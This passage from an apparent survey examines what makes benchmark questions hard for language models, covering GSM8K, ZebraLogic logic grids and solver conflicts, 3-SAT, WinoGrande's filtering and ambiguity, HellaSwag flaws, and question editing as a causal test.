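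Irrelevant text can make problems harder for a model even when it contains no misleading numbers. Strohmaier and colleagues cite a dataset that embeds GSM8K problems in lengthy descriptions, and GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from about 93% to 80% on these versions. That drop is about 1.2 units on the Rasch scale, close to the gap of 1.30 that Cui and colleagues found for longer texts.

Models sometimes make mistakes by applying everyday knowledge that a problem does not need. Vendrow and colleagues found that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet often rounded up when a division had already come out even. In one problem, 4,422 students travel in buses with 6 seats, so they need 737 buses. The model calculated 737 correctly, then argued that a fraction of a bus is impossible and answered 738. In similar problems with a prime number as the answer, it made this mistake 20% of the time. Whether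 the answer is prime would therefore help predict this model's failures, but there is no obvious reason why it would help for other models.

Strohmaier and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, on 287 word problems. The most recent models were almost perfect on problems that can be solved by applying arithmetic to the given numbers, but weaker when the real-world setting was problematic or made no sense. The setting matters in a 1994 problem that asks how many 1-meter planks Steve can get from four 2.5-meter planks. Dividing the total length by 1 meter gives ten, but the right answer is eight because two leftover half-meter pieces do not make a plank. Neither the number of steps nor the size of the numbers explains why this problem is hard.

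### Beyond grade-school problems

The number of steps is a reasonable measure of difficulty in GSM8K because most solutions to a problem are about equally long, and each step is a simple calculation. It is a poor measure for competition problems, where one solution can be much longer than another and the difficult part is finding the short one. For example, adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one takes 99 additions, but a solver who notices that they form 50 pairs, each adding up to 101, needs only one multiplication. A written solution contains only the approach that worked, so it does not show how many others a solver might try first.

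In a grade 4 problem from CMATH, a box contains crickets with 6 legs and spiders with 8, which have 66 legs in total, and the solver must find the number of crickets. Wei and colleagues count five steps in the solution, but they acknowledge that the number depends on the method. Their reference answer is 3 crickets, which leaves 48 legs for 6 spiders. A model that answers 7 gets no credit, even though 7 crickets and 3 spiders also have 66 legs.

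The results of Vendrow and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning matters more as problems move away from plain arithmetic. On the 268 high-school mathematics questions from MMLU in their cleaned benchmarks, which are still easier than competition problems, GPT-4o (August 2024) made 22 errors and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) made 21, while the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made one or two each. The gap was much smaller on GSM8K, where GPT-4o made four errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made three and the reasoning models made one or two. Only 5% of the errors on the high-school set came from faulty questions. Long reasoning lets a model try an approach, check it and start again, and a step count doesn't include this work.

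Countable features also did a poor job of explaining difficulty in another kind of puzzle that calls for insight. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) examines puzzles in which the solver must work out how a language builds its number words. The French word for 90, for example, means "four-twenty-ten", or 4 × 20 + 10, and the solver has to discover both the multiplication and the addition. Language models did extremely poorly on such puzzles. Yet when the researchers varied the mathematical features one at a time, such as the base of the number system, most of these features did not stop sufficiently advanced models from solving the problems.

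## What makes logic problems hard

The number of steps in a word problem depends on which solution someone wrote down. This is mostly not an issue for logic puzzles, because a program can generate them, solve them and measure their structure without a human or machine judge. Researchers can therefore set a puzzle's complexity and check whether accuracy falls as complexity rises.

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 logic grid puzzles for *ZebraLogic*. Each has a row of N houses with M attributes, such as the owner's name, drink and hobby. No two houses share a value for any attribute, and the solver has to fill in the grid from clues such as "Arnold is not in the first house". To make a puzzle, a program draws a random solution, lists the clues that are true of it, and deletes clues one at a time while checking that only one solution remains. It stops when it can delete no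 more, so the puzzles contain no irrelevant clues. They also require no knowledge of the world.

### Two ways to measure a puzzle

The first measure is the number of ways to fill in the grid if the clues are ignored. N values can go into N houses in N! orders, and each of the M attributes has its own order, which gives (N!)^M arrangements. A puzzle with 3 houses and 3 attributes has 6³ = 216, one with 4 of each has about 332,000, and one with 6 of each has about 10^17. The number of houses matters more than the number of attributes. Three houses with five attributes and five houses with three attributes both make 15 cells, but the first puzzle has 7,776 arrangements and the second has 1,728,000.

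The second measure is how often a solver has to backtrack. Z3, a widely used constraint solver, assigns a value, works out what follows, and assigns another. When it reaches a contradiction, it records a conflict, goes back and tries something else. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved by going from one clue to the next.

Two puzzles of the same size can differ in this respect. Both puzzles below have three houses, the owners Arnold, Eric and Peter, and the drinks tea, water and milk, so each has 36 arrangements. Puzzle A is the worked example from Lin and colleagues' prompt, and puzzle B is a variation with the same solution.

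| | Puzzle A | Puzzle B |
|---|---|---|
| Clue 1 | Peter is in the second house | There is one house between Eric and the tea drinker |
| Clue 2 | Arnold is directly left of the water drinker | Peter drinks water |
| Clue 3 | The water drinker is directly left of the milk drinker | Arnold is somewhere to the left of the milk drinker |

In puzzle A, the water drinker has a neighbor on each side, so must be in house 2, with Arnold in house 1 and the milk drinker in house 3. Peter is in house 2, so Eric is in house 3 and Arnold drinks tea.

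No single clue in puzzle B places a person or drink in a specific house. Eric and the tea drinker are at opposite ends, but either could be on the left. If Eric is in house 1 and the tea is in house 3, the milk must be in house 2, because Arnold is to the left of the milk drinker. But that puts Arnold in house 1, where Eric already is. So Eric is in house 3 and the tea is in house 1. Peter drinks water, so he must be in house 2, and the rest follows.

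A solver records a conflict if it first tries Eric in house 1, but may record none if it starts with house 3. Lin and colleagues average the number of conflicts over 32 runs, which reduces the effect of the order in which the solver tries houses. A language model that solves puzzle B in writing has to treat Eric's position as an assumption and, if it leads to a conflict, discard everything derived from it.

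### How accuracy falls with size

Lin and colleagues sorted the puzzles into four groups by number of arrangements: fewer than 10³ (small), 10³ to 10⁶ (medium), 10⁶ to 10^10 (large) and more (extra-large). A model solves a puzzle only if it gets every cell right. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that seven of their 17 models solved:

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Extra-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
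| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.8 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Accuracy also fell quickly for every size of Llama model as conflicts rose. Most models struggled above roughly 10⁷ arrangements or 20 conflicts. The comparison slightly favors o1 because Lin and colleagues ran it three times and kept the best result.

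They conclude that larger models help only on the smaller puzzles, but the percentages partly hide the gain on medium ones. Between Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, accuracy rises by about 42 points on small puzzles and only 22 on medium puzzles. On the Rasch scale, the gains are about 1.9 and 3.7 units respectively, although the second figure is imprecise because the 8B model solved only two medium puzzles. Both models score zero on the extra-large puzzles, so the data cannot show whether the larger one came any closer to solving them.

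Longer reasoning helped much more than larger model size. o1-preview wrote about 5,300 hidden tokens per puzzle, while GPT-4o wrote about 540 tokens. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview used around 400 hidden tokens per conflict. Above 30 conflicts, its hidden tokens no longer grew in proportion to conflicts, so it reasoned less per conflict on the hardest puzzles than on easier ones.

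Lin and colleagues also drew 128 answers per puzzle from GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 69.1% when they counted a puzzle as solved if any answer was right, but scoring this way requires knowing the right answer in advance. Majority vote gave only 37.6%, and asking the model to check its own work gave 33.0%.

The same experiment shows that puzzles within one size group differ a great deal in difficulty. GPT-4o solved 2.5% of the large puzzles when it gave one answer per puzzle. If every large puzzle had that same chance, 128 answers per puzzle would include at least one correct solution for about 96% of them. The actual figure was 49%. Some large puzzles must therefore be fairly easy for GPT-4o and others almost impossible, and size alone does not distinguish them.

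### Newer models and more backtracking

According to *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026), the best score on ZebraLogic's official leaderboard in June 2026 was still 91.7%, achieved by o3-mini, a model from January 2025. Newer models have probably beaten that score without being added to the leaderboard.

Puzzle size still matters for newer models. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) found that the errors of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, rose steeply with puzzle size, although some were missing answers or wrongly labeled tables rather than faulty logic. Models may also fail on large puzzles because they run out of space. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) kept only 564 puzzles on which every selected reasoning model finished within its limit. On these, larger puzzles still led to longer reasoning and lower accuracy, so a lack of space cannot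 fully explain the errors.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems*, made a variant called ZebraLogic-Hard that needs more backtracking. It has 500 puzzles, 125 in each size group, and averages 59.4 conflicts per puzzle against 28.9 in the original. The table gives the average conflicts in both versions and the percentage of the hard puzzles that two models solved:

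| Group | Conflicts, original | Conflicts, hard | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.3 | 6.0 | 76.8 | 88.8 |
| Medium | 8.0 | 19.8 | 84.8 | 74.4 |
| Large | 27.1 | 50.2 | 72.8 | 46.4 |
| Extra-large | 83.6 | 161.4 | 58.4 | 8.0 |

GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, did better on the extra-large hard puzzles than o1 did on the original ones, which need half as much backtracking. Its 76.8% on the small puzzles is strangely low for such a strong model. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more of them, so some of the failures may come from formatting or from the instruction to output only a table.

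Conflicts and size rise together in this table, so it cannot show which of them causes the failures. Jeon and colleagues also tested models on nurse rostering, which means assigning nurses to shifts under rules about coverage, rest and workload. There they grouped the problems by Z3 conflicts directly. The table shows the percentage of rosters each model got exactly right:

| Model | 0–1 conflicts | 2–4 | 5–9 | 10–31 |
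|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 92.0 | 90.4 | 84.0 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.4, told to reason step by step | 91.2 | 67.2 | 31.2 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.6 | 41.6 | 14.4 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 |

This is the clearest evidence that models fail more often when a problem requires backtracking, although rosters with more conflicts may also be larger or have more rules. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 fails almost every roster that requires more than one wrong guess. With extended reasoning, its accuracy falls by only 14 points from the first group to the last. The effect of backtracking can therefore depend heavily on which version of a model is tested.

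### Whether solver effort measures what is hard for a model

A solver's conflicts do seem to correspond to something that reasoning models do. *SMTrap* (2026) compared the length of reasoning models' output on Sudoku and zebra puzzles with the number of conflicts Z3 encountered, values it chose and consequences it derived. Length correlated most strongly with conflicts, and at only about 0.5 with each of the other two. This makes sense if models write out their contradictions and revisions much as a solver goes through them.

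Jeon and colleagues found a case where extra conflicts made little difference to accuracy. They trained LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that fills in the cells of a grid in any order instead of writing from left to right, on 30,000 generated puzzles. With ordinary decoding, it solved 50.0% of the original extra-large puzzles and 51.2% of the hard ones, which had twice as many conflicts. Its training puzzles came from the same generator as the hard set, which may have made up for the extra backtracking. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same puzzles but writing from left to right, solved only 0.8% of the hard extra-large ones. Conflicts cannot explain the gap between the models because they were the same for both.

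A stricter test uses a problem whose hard region is already known. In 3-SAT, a formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the solver must decide whether any choice of true and false values makes every clause true. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) uses random formulas because they aren't tied to any subject area and their complexity is easy to control. Their difficulty depends on the ratio of clauses to variables. At a ratio of about 4.267, a random formula is equally likely to have a solution or not. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024) describes the region around this ratio as hard and the regions on both sides as easy. Almost any assignment works when there are few clauses, and a contradiction soon appears when there are many.

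Language models do not seem to find logic formulas hardest where conventional solvers do. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on formulas with 75 variables at five clause-to-variable ratios from 3.5 to 5.5, with 320 formulas at each ratio. A conventional solver's work peaked near a ratio of 4.26, but the models' accuracy showed no matching drop. The models tended to call every formula satisfiable, so their accuracy was high at 3.5, where nearly every formula is satisfiable, and low at 5.5, where almost none is.

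Some of this evidence is weak. Zhang and colleagues asked each model how many branches it had explored, and that count may have little to do with the reasoning the model did. Formulas also get longer as the ratio of clauses to variables rises. At 75 variables, raising the ratio from 3.5 to 5.5 increases the number of clauses from about 260 to about 410. A solver quickly finds the contradictions in the longer formula, but a language model has to find them in a long text.

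Zhang and colleagues paired nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and counted a pair only if the model got both right. A model that always answers "satisfiable" therefore scores zero on pairs, though it would score 50% on single formulas. On 3-SAT, the models had very limited ability beyond about 25 variables. On 2-SAT, where each clause has only two parts, GPT-5, o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning model did very well even with more than 50 variables. A program can solve 2-SAT by following implications, without searching through combinations. So the theory seems to separate easy problems from hard ones, even though the solver's peak within 3-SAT doesn't appear in the models' results.

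Solver effort matters much less when a model can hand the search to a program. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, had GPT-4o translate ZebraLogic puzzles into Python code for a constraint solver. Accuracy rose from 28.2% to 71.7%, and on the hard puzzles from 8.9% to 62.1%. CodeLlama-13B, a much weaker model, reached 35.2% with the solver, better than GPT-4o without one. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* reports 97.9% for a 24-billion-parameter model paired with a solver. The remaining difficulty for such a system is translating the clues correctly.

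Translating problems into code was the bigger obstacle on EntailmentBank, where the solver combines everyday facts in several steps to reach a conclusion. GPT-4o scored 81.8% when it reasoned in words and 27.4% when it wrote code in Prolog, a logic programming language. The code left out rules that the problems only implied. He and Wang conclude that GPT-4o handles shallow chains of deduction well but does poorly on problems that need repeated backtracking. Their datasets differ in more than depth, so the results are only indirect evidence of how chain length affects difficulty.

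### Ordering questions in BBH

The three ordering subtasks in BBH-structured are small relatives of the zebra puzzle, with several objects but only one attribute, their position. Three objects have 6 possible orders, five have 120 and seven have 5,040. The hypotheses of Cui and colleagues agree with the ZebraLogic results. The table lists three of the top five, and the last column gives the share of the variance that each accounts for on its own, calculated as for GSM8K:

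| Property of the item | Gap in difficulty | Coverage | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires ordering at least five entities | 1.43 | 23.6% | 27% |
| Asks for a position that depends on the whole order | 1.35 | 16.8% | 18% |
| Has many plausible answer choices | 0.65 | 29.3% | 6% |

The first property alone explains more of the variation in BBH-structured than any single hypothesis does in GSM8K. But the first two properties overlap, since a question about the second-cheapest of seven fruits usually has both.

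The second property matters because a solver may need only a small part of a large puzzle. If a clue says that the gray book is the leftmost and the question is which book is leftmost, the solver doesn't have to work out the order, even with seven books. If each ordering subtask has 250 items, those with five and seven objects make up about 36% of BBH-structured, but the judge marked only 23.6% of the test items as requiring an order of five or more. The judge may have left out questions that can be answered from one or two clues. If so, part of the 1.43-unit gap reflects the need to rebuild the order rather than the number of objects.

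Guessing probably contributes too, because the ordering questions have one answer option per object. For models that only guess, going from three options to seven adds 1.1 units of difficulty on the Rasch scale. Many models in the pool were weak, so guessing may explain some of the difficulty of long ordering questions, and perhaps much of the 0.65 for plausible choices. ZebraLogic avoids this problem because a model has almost no chance of guessing a whole grid.

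### Rules in industrial maintenance

Logical structure also appears in questions that require outside knowledge, where it can have the opposite effect. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) turned 118 rules for monitoring equipment such as boilers and chillers into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. A rule might state that a chiller is switched off but has been drawing more than 5 kW for three hours, and the model has to pick the most likely cause, here an oil heater. Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, answered 78% of the questions correctly.

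De Silva and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether this model answers a question correctly. Its intercept is 1.353, and its four features have these coefficients:

| Feature | Coefficient | Odds of success multiplied by | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical connectives (and, or, not) | +0.851 | 2.34 | 0.067 |
| Arithmetic and comparison operations | −0.627 | 0.53 | 0.056 |
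| Length of the question | +0.122 | 1.13 | 0.040 |
| Number of answer options | −0.023 | 0.98 | 0.030 |

Arithmetic made failure more likely, as one would expect, but rules with more connectives were easier. De Silva and colleagues suggest that a longer rule gives the model more structure to work with. Rules with more conditions may also be easier because they describe the fault more precisely and leave fewer plausible causes.

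They interpret the second coefficient as meaning that each extra operation cuts the odds of success by 47%, which is probably wrong. With every feature at zero, the regression predicts a success rate of 79%, almost the same as the model's actual average. This suggests that they rescaled the features so that zero means an average question, in which case the 47% would apply to an increase of one standard deviation, not one operation. The two large coefficients may also be partly due to overlap between connectives and comparisons, which tend to increase together because most conditions contain a comparison, such as "above 5 kW". When two features overlap like this, a regression can give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative one.

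The standard errors are also too small, because the regression seems to treat the 6,690 questions as independent, while questions from the same rule tend to succeed or fail together. De Silva and colleagues estimate that their questions carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. Their more cautious correction makes the standard errors about six times larger. The first two coefficients are then close to the usual threshold for significance, and the effect of length is well short of it. The four features also explain very little, with a pseudo-R² (a rough equivalent of R² for yes/no outcomes) of 0.040.

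Changing the wording of the same rules had a clearer effect. When De Silva and colleagues rewrote the symbolic conditions as ordinary prose, the accuracy of 17 models fell by 4.2 points on average. In another test, which used ten answer options, they shuffled the conditions and options, relabeled the options and reworded the question. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy stayed at about 60%, but it answered only 48% of the questions correctly in both versions. About one in five of the questions it got right after shuffling were ones it had got wrong before, which no measure of the rule's logic could predict. Because the test made several changes at once, it does not isolate the effect of the order of the conditions.

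The most striking failure came when De Silva and colleagues reversed the comparisons, so that "above" became "below". The original answer no longer followed, and they added "None of the above" as the correct choice. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it on only about a fifth of the questions and kept the original answer on 63%. Some actions, such as recalibrating a sensor, might suit a reading that is too low as well as one that is too high, so the test may overstate the problem. Even so, it suggests that a question becomes much harder when its conditions contradict the answer that usually goes with a rule of that form. A solver's conflict count does not measure this kind of difficulty, because a solver does not rely on expectations about the answer.

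## What makes commonsense questions hard

A commonsense question leaves out a fact needed to answer it because the writer expects any reader to know it, whereas a zebra puzzle contains every fact the solver needs. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives an example roughly like this: Robert got up at nine and Samuel at six, so ___ had less time to get ready for school. The options are Robert and Samuel, and the answer is Robert.

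The sentence gives two waking times but no start time for school. The solver has to assume that both boys must be ready at about the same hour, so the one who gets up later has less time. If Robert's classes began in the afternoon, the answer could be Samuel.

Crowd workers wrote WinoGrande questions in pairs called twins, which differ only in a word or two. In the twin of this question, "more" replaces "less", and the answer becomes Samuel. Both versions have the same length, names, numbers and sentence structure, so word and clause counts can't explain any difference in how hard they are for models.

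Counting reasoning steps does not work either. WinoGrande has no worked solutions, and people would write them differently. One person might write a single step (Robert got up later), and another might write three. A constraint solver such as Z3 can't measure the difficulty because it needs every rule in advance, and most of the problem is finding the missing rule. Once someone adds that both boys have the same deadline, only a comparison of two numbers remains. Researchers therefore have to describe these questions by judging what kind of knowledge they need.

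### The hypotheses for WinoGrande

The table shows seven of the hypotheses that Cui and colleagues report for WinoGrande. They highlight the first five, and the last two come from the list of 44 they used to predict difficulty. The share of variance is calculated in the same way as for the other benchmarks.

| Property of the item | Gap in difficulty | 95% interval | Coverage | Share of variance |
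|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on an unstated intermediate cause | 0.92 | 0.45 to 1.39 | 26% | 6% |
| Needs physical or spatial knowledge | 0.74 | 0.22 to 1.26 | 21% | 3% |
| Requires separating roles in a social situation | 0.74 | 0.20 to 1.29 | 20% | 3% |
| Needs a link across a contrast or concession | 0.60 | 0.06 to 1.18 | 17% | 2% |
| Has a contrast word that reverses an expectation | 0.11 | −0.51 to 0.77 | 14% | 0% |
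| Needs inverse or counterintuitive reasoning | 1.03 | 0.46 to 1.61 | 16% | 5% |
| Can be answered from a direct word association | −0.57 | −1.04 to −0.08 | 23% | 2% |

Some questions leave an intermediate cause unstated. In one, cows hate eating corn and the farmer has more of it to harvest, so the solver has to infer that the cows ate less of it. A model that answers an ordinary question correctly 73% of the time would correctly answer one that is 0.92 units harder about 52% of the time.

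The gap of 0.92 is probably too large, though. Two other hypotheses describe almost the same property, and their gaps are only 0.39 and 0.43. The judge marked 26% of the test questions as having the property under the first description, and 32% and 47% under the other two, so the size of the effect depends on how broadly the judge interpreted it.

Contrast words such as "although" and "but" seem to matter little. The interval for one of the two contrast hypotheses barely excludes zero, and the gap for the other is close to zero. Questions get harder when the right answer isn't the obvious one, as when boots don't fit because the socks are too large, not because the boots are too small. They are easier when one word strongly suggests the answer, as "chainsaw" suggests a tree cutter.

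The predictor that used all 44 hypotheses did best on new questions, with an R² of 0.09. Its typical error was 1.60 units, compared with 1.68 for always guessing the average difficulty.

Some of the hypotheses were also badly worded. At least a third mention "the harder question" or "the easier question", probably because Gemini wrote them while comparing hard and easy examples. A judge that sees one question at a time has nothing to compare it with. Of the five hypotheses that matched none of the 254 test questions, four had this wording. Better wording might raise the R² a little, but neural networks that used no hypotheses also failed, so the main reason for the low R² probably lies in the questions or the difficulty estimates.

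### What the filter removed

The filter that WinoGrande's makers used against statistical giveaways may also have removed much of the link between a question's text and its difficulty.

Sakaguchi and colleagues collected about 77,000 questions. Three other workers checked each one, and about 53,000 passed. To pass, a question needed a majority of the three to pick the right answer. The workers also had to agree that one option was clearly more plausible and that the words next to the pronoun did not give the answer away. The researchers then ran the filter, which is called AFLITE:

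1. They trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and discarded those questions.
2. They used RoBERTa to turn each of the remaining 47,000 questions into a vector.
3. They drew 10,000 questions at random, trained a simple linear classifier to pick the right option from the vector alone, and tested it on the rest. They did this 64 times.
4. They scored each question by the share of its test predictions that were right.
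5. They removed the 500 questions with the highest scores, provided that each scored at least 0.75, and went back to step 3.

The filter stops when a round finds fewer than 500 questions to remove or when fewer than 10,000 remain. If 50 of the 64 classifiers are tested on a question and 40 of those answer it correctly, the question scores 0.80 and may be removed. The filter took more than 60 rounds to reduce the set to 12,282 questions.

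In one pair of questions that the filter caught, William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, and the solver has to say who was weak in one question and who was strong in the other. A classifier can answer by matching the negative word to the person described less favorably, without knowing anything about climbing. Before filtering, questions whose answer was the first option had clearly different vectors from those whose answer was the second. The KL divergence between the two groups fell from 2.53 to 0.12 after filtering, but only to 2.51 when questions were deleted at random. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the test questions when it saw whole sentences and 50.0% when it saw only the part starting just before the blank.

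The filter checked whether a pattern revealed the answer and did not measure difficulty. But questions with such patterns are usually easy for models, so the filter probably removed many questions that were easy for a visible reason. The remaining differences in difficulty would then be harder to predict from the text.

This can only be part of the explanation, because some giveaways remained after filtering. The judge found a direct word association in 23% of the test questions. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) points out that many of the filtered sentences do not meet the criteria of the original Winograd Schema Challenge, the set of 273 expert-written questions that inspired WinoGrande. According to *Back to Square One* (2021), later researchers labeled even 37 of those 273 as associative.

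A direct test would be to estimate the difficulty of the roughly 31,000 questions that the filter removed and see whether the hypotheses predict it better. However, the makers released those questions as training data, so some models may have learned the answers.

### Ambiguous and mislabeled questions

Sakaguchi and colleagues calculated the 94% human score from the majority answer of three workers. The majority disagreed with the labeled answer on about 75 of the 1,267 validation questions. Some of these disagreements may be careless mistakes, but other questions probably have two defensible answers or a wrong label.

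Even a few faulty questions could account for much of the unexplained variation. If 6% of the questions were faulty and 3 units harder than the rest, they would account for about 18% of the variance in difficulty, twice as much as all 44 hypotheses together explain. The assumed 3 units is less than the 3.70 units for wrong reference answers in GSM8K.

A feature that identifies faulty answers worked on GSM8K because the judge could check the reference solution. WinoGrande gives only a name or a noun as the answer, so the judge can't easily tell a mistake from a hard question. For example, one of Cui and colleagues' hypotheses is about answers that defy expectations, and in one of its examples a sprain, not a foot, is "too fat". This looks more like bad writing than a test of common sense. Only one test question matched the hypothesis, and it was 4.58 units harder than the average of the others.

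### Guessing between two options

When questions have two options, guessing makes hard questions look more alike in difficulty. Suppose 10% of models know the answer to one question, 50% know the answer to another, and the rest guess. Accuracy would then be 55% on the first question and 75% on the second, a gap of about 0.9 Rasch units. Without guessing, the accuracies would be 10% and 50%, and the gap would be about 2.2 units.

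Random guessing also adds noise, but very little with thousands of models. Even if the 5,000 models carried only as much information as 500 independent ones, chance would shift an item's difficulty by about 0.1 units. WinoGrande difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.67 units, so this noise would account for less than 1% of their variance.

A shared bias is a more serious problem because adding more models does not average it out. The leaderboard compares the probabilities of the two options, so a model that can't solve the question still leans towards one of them, perhaps because of the names or their order. If most weak models lean towards Robert, they get the "less" version of the waking question right and the "more" version wrong. The Rasch model would then rate the "less" version as easy and the "more" version as hard, although both need the same knowledge.

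Nearly all the hypotheses would rate both twins equally hard, so they could not predict a difference in difficulty between them. Comparing the difficulties of twins would show how common such differences are, but the filter often removed only one of a pair. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the remaining questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* puts the share at slightly more than half.

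### How well people can judge difficulty

People also struggle to tell which WinoGrande questions are hard for models. Ding and colleagues asked 50 participants to compare pairs of questions, 100 pairs from each dataset, and took the majority of five votes on each pair. The majority agreed with the measured difficulty on 73.4% of WinoGrande pairs, compared with 94.2% of GSM8K pairs. Many participants said they could not easily rank the WinoGrande pairs.

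Cui and colleagues convert the 73.4% into a ceiling on R² of about 0.45. The calculation assumes that the difficulty people perceive and the difficulty measured from models follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning that both are bell-shaped and related by a straight line with correlation r. For two questions drawn at random, the chance that both measures rank them the same way is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

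If the two measures are unrelated, r is 0 and they agree on half of the pairs. If r is 1, they agree on every pair. Solving for r gives

r = sin(π(P − 1/2)) = sin(π × 0.234) ≈ 0.67

and squaring it gives R² ≈ 0.45. The agreement has a margin of error of 4 points, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.58.

This limit applies only to how much of the difficulty the panel's judgments could explain. Other features can capture patterns that people don't notice, such as models' tendency to choose the first name in a sentence. If that bias causes many of the failures, a predictor that uses it could exceed 0.45. A larger panel might also do better than a majority of five.

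The 0.45 may also be too high. Ding and colleagues chose the models behind their difficulty estimates partly to match human judgments, but Cui and colleagues fitted their estimates to a different pool of models, and people might agree less with those estimates.

The predictors' best R², 0.09, is far below 0.45, so the panel picked up information about difficulty that the predictors did not capture. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, did no better than the predictors. It agreed with measured difficulty on 59.7% of WinoGrande pairs, which the same formula converts to an R² of 0.09.

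### Other tests of everyday knowledge and reading

The text of a passage is also a poor guide to how hard the questions about it are. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, had crowd workers write 4,340 multiple-choice questions about passages from seven sources, ranging from children's stories to graduate admission exams. For half of the questions, workers had to try to fool a language model. The researchers measured difficulty as the gap between human accuracy and the average accuracy of eight models, all now several years old.

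The gap between human and model accuracy was almost uncorrelated with passage length (0.01) and word frequency (0.02). Its correlation with reading grade was −0.08, so the gap was slightly smaller for harder texts, possibly because people also made more mistakes on them. Among questions whose answers people agreed on, the gap was largest for the children's stories, at 21 points, and smallest for articles from the magazine *Slate*, at 11.

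The type of reasoning mattered more. Sugawara and colleagues labeled the reasoning in 980 questions by hand and found that numerical, logical, and spatial or temporal questions were more common among the hard ones. When they used people's accuracy alone as the measure of difficulty, no type was significantly harder than the others. These types therefore seem to have been hard for the models in particular.

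The wording of the answer options clearly affects accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible ending to a short text. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for flaws in HellaSwag's 10,042 validation questions. The right endings come from real texts, but a 2018 GPT model generated the wrong ones. In 85% of the questions, at least one wrong ending is implausible. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, chose the right ending 72% of the time when that ending was the longest option and 59% of the time otherwise. It scored 62% overall and 54% on questions with an incoherent prompt.

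Many HellaSwag questions barely test common sense. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the text before the endings or replaced it with filler, about 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same. All ten models in one comparison answered 18% of the questions correctly without seeing that text. WinoGrande's options are usually two short nouns or names from the same sentence, so the options alone offer far fewer clues to the answer. This may be another reason why features of the text predict so little about the difficulty of WinoGrande questions.

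Recent models still fail some questions that depend on an unstated fact, even when they know the fact. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue et al., 2026) describes a user who lives 50 meters from a car wash and asks whether to walk or drive there to get the car washed. Some models recommend walking because the distance is short, which leaves the car at home. The researchers wrote 1,145 questions of this kind and tested 12 models from 2025 and 2026 on them. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but it pointed out the problem and refused to go along with it only 54.8% of the time. Eight of the 12 models did so less than 30% of the time.

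These rates overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues chose the questions using a strong model's mistakes. The pattern of failures still helps explain what made the questions hard. Models did worse on questions with more irrelevant numbers, and they could often state the missing fact when the researchers asked about it without the misleading task. Something in the question pointed to the wrong answer, as in WinoGrande's counterintuitive questions.

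The type of trap in a commonsense question isn't enough to predict whether models will answer it correctly. *BrainBench* (2026) gave 100 such questions to eight Claude and GPT models. All eight failed the same three questions on every attempt and solved the same ten every time. One category of only five questions, about actions that defeat their own purpose, included questions from both groups.

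## Editing questions to test what causes difficulty

GSM8K test problems that write a time of day with a colon, such as 5:00, are about 1.5 Rasch units harder than the others. Cui and colleagues report this link for HypotheSAEs, a rival method that looks for patterns in a language model's internal activity. The colon itself probably doesn't cause the difficulty. Problems with clock times often ask how long something lasted, and replacing "5:00" with "five o'clock" doesn't change that calculation.

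A regression can separate the colon from the work only if someone has measured the work too. Editing gets around this. A researcher takes one question, changes a single property, keeps everything else, and gives both versions to the same models. The topic, the story and the quality of the writing are the same in both, so they cannot explain a change in accuracy. The effect of a hypothesis is then the average change in difficulty over the questions that can take the edit:

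Δb = average of (difficulty of the edited question − difficulty of the original)

### Editing benchmark questions

Cui and colleagues drew 50 test questions at random from GSM8K and 50 from BBH-structured. They tried to edit each GSM8K question according to ten hypotheses and each BBH-structured question according to eight. If a question had the property in a hypothesis, a language model (the rewriter) removed or simplified that property. If the question lacked it, the rewriter added it only if a judge decided that it could be added naturally. The rewriter also wrote a new reference answer.

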